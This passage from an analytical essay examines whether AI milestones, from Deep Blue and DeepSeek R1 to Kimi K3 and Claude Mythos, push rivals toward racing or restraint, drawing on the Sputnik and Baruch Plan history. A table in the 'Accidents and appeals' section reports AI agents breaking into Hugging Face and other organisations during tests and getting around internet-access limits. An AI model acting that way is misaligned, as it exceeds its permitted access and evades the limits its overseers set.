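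CSIS objects to the Sputnik comparison because DeepSeek relied on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union built Sputnik without American help. It also argues that AI companies compete continuously, so being first once doesn't decide the winner. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* adds that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could combine them with more computing power. RUSI thinks R1 provided little evidence about whether the newer controls would work, because DeepSeek had bought its H800 chips before the US government restricted them.

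Fist called the comparison "technically misleading", because DeepSeek's models were about as good as American ones from eight months earlier and anyone could download them. He was more worried that published research had caught Washington off guard. He wanted the government to hire a team of specialists to assess foreign models before they became news. The proposal was sensible, since a government that had understood the V3 paper in December would have had a month to consider its response.

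Critics who reject the comparison between DeepSeek's release and Sputnik are right about the technology, but some of their objections also apply to Sputnik. The United States could probably have launched a satellite first, and its missiles were not behind. Sputnik was important because the shock led to new agencies, laws and budgets. The comparison fails because DeepSeek's release led to far less of this, which is not the reason critics usually give.

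A year later, in *DeepSought*, Siegler (2026) called the episode a "hiccup". DeepSeek's app had dropped out of the top 500 in the American App Store. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the response a "massive overreaction in the West" and estimated that Chinese laboratories were about six months behind. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, dismissed the idea that China lagged as a "fairy tale". Both men were describing their competitors, and Mensch's company also sells open models.

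Hugging Face had much better evidence of a change. By January 2026, people were downloading more new models from China than from any other country. In November 2025, the American company Deep Cogito had released a modified version of DeepSeek's V3, and Hugging Face called it the leading American open-weight model.

### Who gained what

Universities and small companies gained knowledge and a working model they could not have afforded to train. They could use both whether or not they felt threatened. Deep Cogito also belongs in this group, since it could start from V3 instead of paying for its own training run.

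The release mainly gave OpenAI a sense of urgency. OpenAI was already preparing a better reasoning model than R1, but it had to reconsider what it hid and what it gave away. The American government also felt urgency, though for a shorter time and mostly about measures it was already working on.

Moonshot gained both information and motivation from DeepSeek's release. Meta probably did too, since its engineers were studying DeepSeek's methods while its own open models were losing their lead, but there is too little evidence about what its war rooms found to be sure. Baidu gained a strong reason to change its strategy, and it put R1, a better model than its own, into its search engine. The effect on Alibaba is the hardest to judge. Alibaba already had the skills, the open models and the spending before January 2025, and DeepSeek may have done little more than give it a good time to announce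 them.

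## Which AI milestones failed to provoke rivals, and why?

In July 2025, six months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model that beat DeepSeek's V3 on several standard tests. The US government hardly reacted. Other AI milestones, including some that were front-page news, have drawn just as little response.

Identifying what provokes rivals requires comparing famous shocks with milestones that provoked nobody. Sputnik and AlphaGo's match in Seoul both had huge audiences, but if a milestone with a similar audience provoked nobody, audience size alone cannot explain the reaction. This section counts a milestone as having failed to provoke rivals if no change in a named rival's budget, organisation or plans within about a year can be traced to it. InstructGPT and V3 also caused little alarm, but ChatGPT and R1 followed too soon to show how long rivals would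 have stayed calm.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in New York. More than 200 reporters came, and expert commentators had unanimously predicted an easy win for Kasparov, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*. Computer scientists had for decades treated chess as a yardstick for AI, as Scientific American notes.

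Japan had the most obvious reason of any government to respond. In 1982 it had launched the Fifth Generation project to overtake American computing with machines designed for AI. The project cost about 54 billion yen and disappointed its sponsors. A successor, the Real World Computing programme, began its second five-year phase in April 1997, a month before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, and continued as planned. Japan could have afforded more, since it had just adopted a plan to spend 17 trillion yen on science and technology over five years, but no new national AI programme seems to have followed the match. The record is thinner than for later cases, although a government that wanted to respond to such a public event would probably have done so publicly.

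Rivals also learned little from Deep Blue that they could use elsewhere, because it relied on special chips that examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A ministry could reasonably conclude that chess was easier for computers than people had thought.

### AlphaGo outside East Asia

AlphaGo probably brought China's AI plan forward, and two days after the match in Seoul, South Korea pledged a trillion won. The European Commission did nothing comparable. It published its first AI strategy in April 2018, 25 months after the match, and promised €1.5 billion over three years. The strategy cited China's national plan, so AlphaGo may have influenced Europe indirectly. France began work on an AI strategy in January 2017, but little evidence connects it with AlphaGo.

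The American government came closer to reacting. In May 2016 the White House announced a series of public workshops on AI and a committee to coordinate federal agencies. These led to the reports that Chinese officials later studied. But the workshops were largely about law, jobs and safety, and federal spending on unclassified AI research rose only from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016. A year after the match, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen".

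Governments reacted differently to the same match because their circumstances differed. Few Europeans or Americans played Go. DeepMind was owned by an American company and based in London, and Britain was still in the European Union, so neither the American government nor the EU had much reason to see the result as a defeat. China also had Pan Yunhe's study ready to turn into a national programme, while the European Commission had nothing similar.

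### GPT-3 and Wu Dao 2.0

GPT-3 motivated some rival laboratories, but most governments ignored it. The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time. The Commission's proposal of April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, classified AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules later, working much more urgently after ChatGPT. Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce on these models five months after ChatGPT appeared, but took no similar step after GPT-3. The US Congress passed a law to coordinate AI research in January 2021, but members had introduced a version of it before OpenAI published GPT-3.

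China is a partial exception because a state-backed research institute responded within five months, though no national plan changed. In October 2020 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is supported by the city government and the science ministry, began Wu Dao, a project to build large models.

On 1 June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI and Google seem to have carried on as before. PaLM, which Google announced ten months later, had less than a third as many parameters as Wu Dao 2.0, and OpenAI's InstructGPT models were smaller still.

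The number of weights made Wu Dao 2.0 sound more impressive than it was. It was a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only a small part of the model for each word. Google had already published a similar model with 1.6 trillion weights that January. Few people outside China could try Wu Dao 2.0. American companies did notice the academy. In 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Nikkei Asia that it was one of the three organisations at the forefront of AI.

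### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal* judged K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin", but expected it to cause a slower shock than DeepSeek's R1 had. R1 had attracted people outside the field because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, and the public had already learned from DeepSeek that a final training run could be cheap.

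Washington was moving towards looser export controls when K2 came out. Six days later, Axios' *White House loosens export control grip* (2025) reported that the administration was signalling more openness to Chinese access to American technology. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese buyers have Nvidia's H200 chips in exchange for a share of the sales, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Blurs State-Private Boundaries in AI Battle* (2025) described a consensus in Washington that month that the United States was ahead for now.

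Two American initiatives came soon after K2 but were probably not responses to it. The AI Action Plan appeared 12 days after K2's release, but President Trump had ordered it in January. In August, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for open American models, an award that must have taken more than a month to arrange. Sam Altman delayed OpenAI's own open model on the day K2 came out, and many people thought K2 was the reason, but somebody at OpenAI told Interconnects that this was very likely untrue.

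A year later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and American officials reacted within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's most powerful model and suggested the company had evaded chip controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Moonshot attributed K3's improvement to changes in the model's architecture and denied it came from distillation.

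K3 came much closer to the best American models. The Korea Times' *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) describes fears in Silicon Valley that China's lag had shrunk from months to weeks. K3 also threatened the income of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepared to go public. Politics had changed too. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, but officials who feared stifling innovation blocked them, according to Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, citing Axios. By July 2026, some prominent opponents of such rules had left the administration, and national security hawks had become more vocal.

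Even so, K3 led to less action than seemed likely in the first week. A group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the administration then turned from curbs on Chinese models to making American ones more competitive.

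In November 2026 the government did restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says this could delay Moonshot's next main model until about mid-2027. K3 may have contributed to the decision, but a more immediate cause was the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of a company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to AP's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Rush Doshi, a China official under President Biden, attributed the rule to that scandal. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill with a similar aim in January, six months before K3.

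### What the failures lacked

The table compares the five failures with K3 and Sputnik. The ratings are rough, and hindsight may have influenced them.

| Milestone and rival | Salience to non-specialists | Threat to a core interest | Rival thought itself behind | Plan and coalition ready | Could afford a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, Japan | High | Low | Unclear | No | Yes |
| AlphaGo, European Commission | Medium | Low | Not clearly | No | Yes |
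| GPT-3, European Union | Low | Low | Yes | Only for regulation | Yes |
| Wu Dao 2.0, OpenAI and Google | Low | Low | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2, United States | Low | Medium | No | Draft rules, too little support | At a diplomatic cost |
| Kimi K3, United States | High | High | Some feared so | More support, strong opposition | At a diplomatic cost |
| Sputnik, United States | High | High | Yes | Mostly | Yes |

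None of the five milestones that failed to provoke rivals clearly threatened something the rival considered vital. Deep Blue was highly salient, and OpenAI and Google had the money and plans to respond to Wu Dao 2.0, so neither salience nor readiness to respond is enough by itself. Believing oneself behind is not enough either. The European Commission had acknowledged in 2018 that Europe lagged in private investment in AI, but it still gave GPT-3 little attention.

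AlphaGo's effect in China suggests that a milestone can provoke a rival without posing a serious threat. Losing at Go did not endanger China, but the match was famous there and engineers had a proposal almost ready. A prepared plan may therefore make up for a weak threat, at least when the milestone only has to speed the plan up.

Money was rarely the obstacle, but a response can have other drawbacks. By June 2026 an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Similar worries may have discouraged a response to K2, though there is no direct evidence of this.

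### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, which Grace (2021) discusses in a reply to him. Smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five of eight groups of three did not react. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explained that nobody wants to look frightened, so people act calm and take each other's calm as a sign of safety.

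In his view, the main function of a fire alarm is to create *common knowledge*. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thought no AI milestone could do this, because people can always dispute what it means. After Deep Blue, they could say that chess required less intelligence than they had assumed. Researchers who don't yet see how to build AGI will keep calling it distant, and outsiders don't know what the leading project has already solved. He therefore expected people's uncertainty to stay about the same until AGI existed.

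Sputnik created something like common knowledge. Before the launch, a senator who called for more missiles could look like an alarmist, but afterwards Eisenhower had to explain why he was calm. R1's popular app may have created similar common knowledge among investors, who had little to gain from selling shares because of the V3 paper while everyone else ignored it.

But Americans agreed only that a rival had done something impressive. They did not have to agree on how close a technology was to a dangerous threshold, which was Yudkowsky's subject. He wanted people to begin work on making AGI safe, and a shock that makes a government compete harder does not show whether a milestone could prompt that work. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by building a bomb. Grace suggests Hiroshima as a natural moment for the whole world to take nuclear weapons seriously, but she finds it unclear what the equivalent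 of leaving the building during a fire alarm would have been.

Common knowledge also matters less when one person is in charge. Stalin and Google's Sundar Pichai could order a response without waiting for others to admit they were worried. The decisions of legislators and stock market investors depend much more on what they expect each other to do.

Grace doubts that even real fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm rings and the people sitting with calm actors stay where they are. She thinks concern usually grows in steps, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first.

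Washington's response to Chinese open models fits her account better. Officials banned DeepSeek from some government devices in early 2025 and drafted wider rules that summer. Anthropic warned lawmakers about distillation early in 2026, and the interagency panel had approved its blacklist by June. K3 caused the loudest alarm after 18 months of growing concern. K2 may have added to that concern without any visible effect within a year, so this section's definition of failure could miss its contribution.

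### Secret responses and sound judgement

Rivals that seem to ignore a milestone may be responding in secret. DeepMind had trained Gopher a year before outsiders heard of it, and the Commerce Department's draft rules became public about a year after officials wrote them. Reports on those drafts do not say in which month they were written or mention K2, so K2 might have helped prompt them. Fourteen months after Wu Dao 2.0 was announced, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, whose size it has never disclosed, so even the evidence that American laboratories ignored Wu Dao 2.0 is incomplete.

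A secret response to a milestone should eventually leave traces, such as unexplained chip purchases, government budget records released later, or a product that began earlier than anyone knew. To be evidence of a response, these traces would have to date from soon after the milestone and mention it, or at least depart from earlier plans. No sign of a hidden national programme has emerged in the nearly 30 years since Deep Blue, so secrecy is an unlikely explanation in that case, but it is too early to tell for K2.

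Rivals may also have judged correctly that a milestone was unimportant. This explanation seems right for Deep Blue, whose methods had few other uses, and for Wu Dao 2.0, which had little influence on later models. It seems wrong for GPT-3, since European legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law they were already negotiating.

K2 is harder to judge. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found even the later K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, so K2 probably gave Washington little cause for alarm about hacking. The commercial effect was larger. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the coding company Cursor built a model on K2's successor, K2.5, and that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used K2.5's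 outputs to train one of its own models.

A rival can also be right to do nothing without ever having examined the milestone. If it did examine the milestone, there should be an assessment from the time that gives its reasons for not responding. A rival that was interested but lacked support should have left rejected proposals, like the Commerce Department's drafts. If neither exists, the rival probably wasn't paying attention. The US government's AI testing centre examined DeepSeek's models in 2025 and warned of security weaknesses and censorship, so American officials were at least studying Chinese open models in the year K2 came out.

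## Can a demonstration lead rivals to restraint instead of a race?

Restraint means slowing down, limiting a release or accepting controls because of what a rival has seen in a demonstration. A rival that ignores the demonstration does not count, because it may never have considered acting. A demonstration could lead to restraint in three ways: the rival may decide that the leader is too far ahead to catch, both sides may fear the technology enough to negotiate, or the leader may hold a capability back and show others that they can do the same without losing too much.

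Race models provide some support for the idea that a laggard will give up. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states compete less when they discover that they are far apart. But a large gap does not always have this effect. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which research brings smaller benefits on the way to a decisive technology. If those benefits are low, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out. If they are high and coming first matters a great deal, the laggard stays out only if it is close enough to make the leader offer a deal, in which the laggard gives up the dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

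To keep a rival out of a race, the leader has to share knowledge instead of paying. Suppose the battery firm Alder pays its rival Birch every year to stay out. Alder's lead keeps growing, and once Birch can no longer catch up, Alder has no reason to keep paying. Birch can foresee this, so it refuses. A single large payment also fails, because Birch could take the money and race anyway. Sharing Alder's other research keeps Birch close enough to resume the race if Alder cheats.

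Stafford and Trager see a similar bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to build nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. They count about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and nine that have, though they accept that alliances also helped keep that number low.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Hiroshima prompted both Stalin's crash programme and proposals to control the bomb internationally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had raised the idea of international control with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that such proposals became widespread only after August 1945. That December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

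The American proposal came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Their consultants, led by Oppenheimer, finished a report in March 1946. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), it proposed an international authority that would own and control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. The authority would rely more on ownership than on inspection. An inspector at a national enrichment plant would have to judge what its owners intended, but if no country were allowed such a plant, finding one would prove a violation.

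President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments that no country could veto, and under his proposal the United States would keep its bombs until it was satisfied with the controls. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying atomic weapons first and working out the controls afterwards.

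Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and end its bomb project while the United States was still armed. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini.

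Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

The Soviet project did not slow down during the talks. The United Nations set up its commission on 24 January 1946, and the next day Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale". When the commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December, with the Soviet Union abstaining, Kurchatov's first reactor had been running for less than a week. Stalin could negotiate and race at the same time, and the country without a bomb had the most to lose from a freeze. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding too much from a single case, especially one with little evidence about the Soviet side.

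### A model that Anthropic described but did not sell

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. The company's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. aicentral's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that Anthropic gave 12 partner organisations and roughly 40 other groups access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

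Anthropic thus publicised the capability while restricting access to it. Competitors could learn how well the model worked, but most could not study its answers or train their own models on them. A Chinese publication for company founders, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, saw this as bad news for laboratories that were behind. Restricted access probably weakened the informational effect, while the publicity gave competitors good reason to feel threatened.

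OpenAI responded partly by offering restricted access of its own. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI said it would extend its vetting programme to thousands of individual security workers and hundreds of teams, and offer some of them a model with fewer restrictions. But OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) dates the programme to February, two months before Mythos. OpenAI also argues in the post that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads like a criticism of Anthropic's approach. On a podcast, Sam Altman more bluntly accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

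OpenAI also had a comparable model within weeks. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). With so few attempts, the difference means little. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, with stricter safeguards than the version for vetted security workers. It could hardly have developed the model in the two weeks after the Mythos announcement, so the announcement did not prompt the project, though it may have affected the release.

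Google was one of the Glasswing partners, so it had access to Mythos. It also shared information with OpenAI and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Aicentral presents the sharing as a response to Mythos, but it also says Bloomberg reported the arrangement the day before the launch.

**Chinese laboratories** do not seem to have copied the restriction. In June Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Punto Informatico's *Gli USA limitano Mythos 5 e GPT-5.6, la Cina riduce il gap* reports that some researchers found it about as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, the version after Mythos Preview, and that the security company 360 claimed its own model matched Mythos Preview. Both claims are doubtful, because even Kimi K3 later did much worse than other leading models in government cyber tests. Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic said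 about Mythos, but there is no sign that any Chinese laboratory gave up.

The US government went further than Anthropic had. In June President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for the public, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later the government let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration approved, but said this should not become the long-term default (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). These limits came from a government regulating American companies, not from one rival holding back because another had.

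### Accidents and appeals

The most costly restraint of 2026 came after companies had problems with their own systems.

| Date | Step | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test |
| August | Anthropic reports halting outside cyber tests and pausing some training | Apparently, its models' break-ins at three organisations |
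| September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around limits on internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |

A company's own accident mainly teaches it about its safeguards, while a competitor's success teaches it that it may be losing. Both can cause alarm, but the accident encourages restraint and the competitor's success encourages racing. The distinction is less clear for Anthropic, which disclosed its break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face reported the attack. OpenAI's accident may have led Anthropic to examine its own tests more closely. If so, a competitor's failure encouraged caution, which a competitor's success had not done.

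OpenAI's pause in September did not spread through the industry. Google announced its next main model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week, although it restricted access at first.

There were also direct appeals to slow down, including an employees' letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry had to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

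Altman matched the one step that Anthropic had been willing to take alone, which was to let in evaluators. A company can do this without slowing down, although the evaluators may find dangers that lead to a delay. Coordinating the pace is harder because each company would have to trust the others to slow down too, much as the American and Soviet governments would have had to trust each other in 1946.

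### Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Those calls and the summer's accidents probably mattered more than any single demonstration by a rival. The incident channel fits that explanation because it addresses accidents and doesn't limit what either country can build.

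Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, which Beijing opposed.

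Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account was vaguer. In the passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the regional summit that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The leaders announced no major breakthrough.

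These agreements require much less than the Baruch Plan did. Neither country has to admit inspectors, hand over facilities or stop building anything, so both can talk while they compete. That makes agreements easier to reach, but it also makes them weak evidence of restraint.

### Is the restraint real?

Declared restraint can be a tactic. The Baruch Plan failed, but the encyclopedia entry *Baruch Plan* notes that it let Americans believe they had proved their good intentions and blame the Soviet Union for the arms race. Anthropic also had reasons besides safety to limit access to Mythos. *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, an iPress.ua summary of a Bloomberg article, notes that the model was expensive to run, that Anthropic was struggling to meet demand for its existing products, and that limited access would make the model harder to copy.

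The restriction was also brief. On 9 June, two months after announcing Mythos, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. The company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic said better safeguards made the release possible. Fable 5 blocked responses in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and in most cases a weaker model answered instead, so the company was still withholding the most dangerous capabilities from the public.

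Anthropic has since widened access to those capabilities too, introducing three levels of access for qualified security workers on 6 October, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). This is similar to the system OpenAI had expanded in April. Both companies now restrict dangerous cyber capabilities in similar ways, but both are still building stronger models.

Releases and spending also continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. By the end of September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In the spring, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, far more than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

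Amodei and Altman may still have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. But agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice. OpenAI gave up much more when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so those decisions are better evidence of restraint. It made them because of its own incidents and tests, not because a rival had shown restraint.
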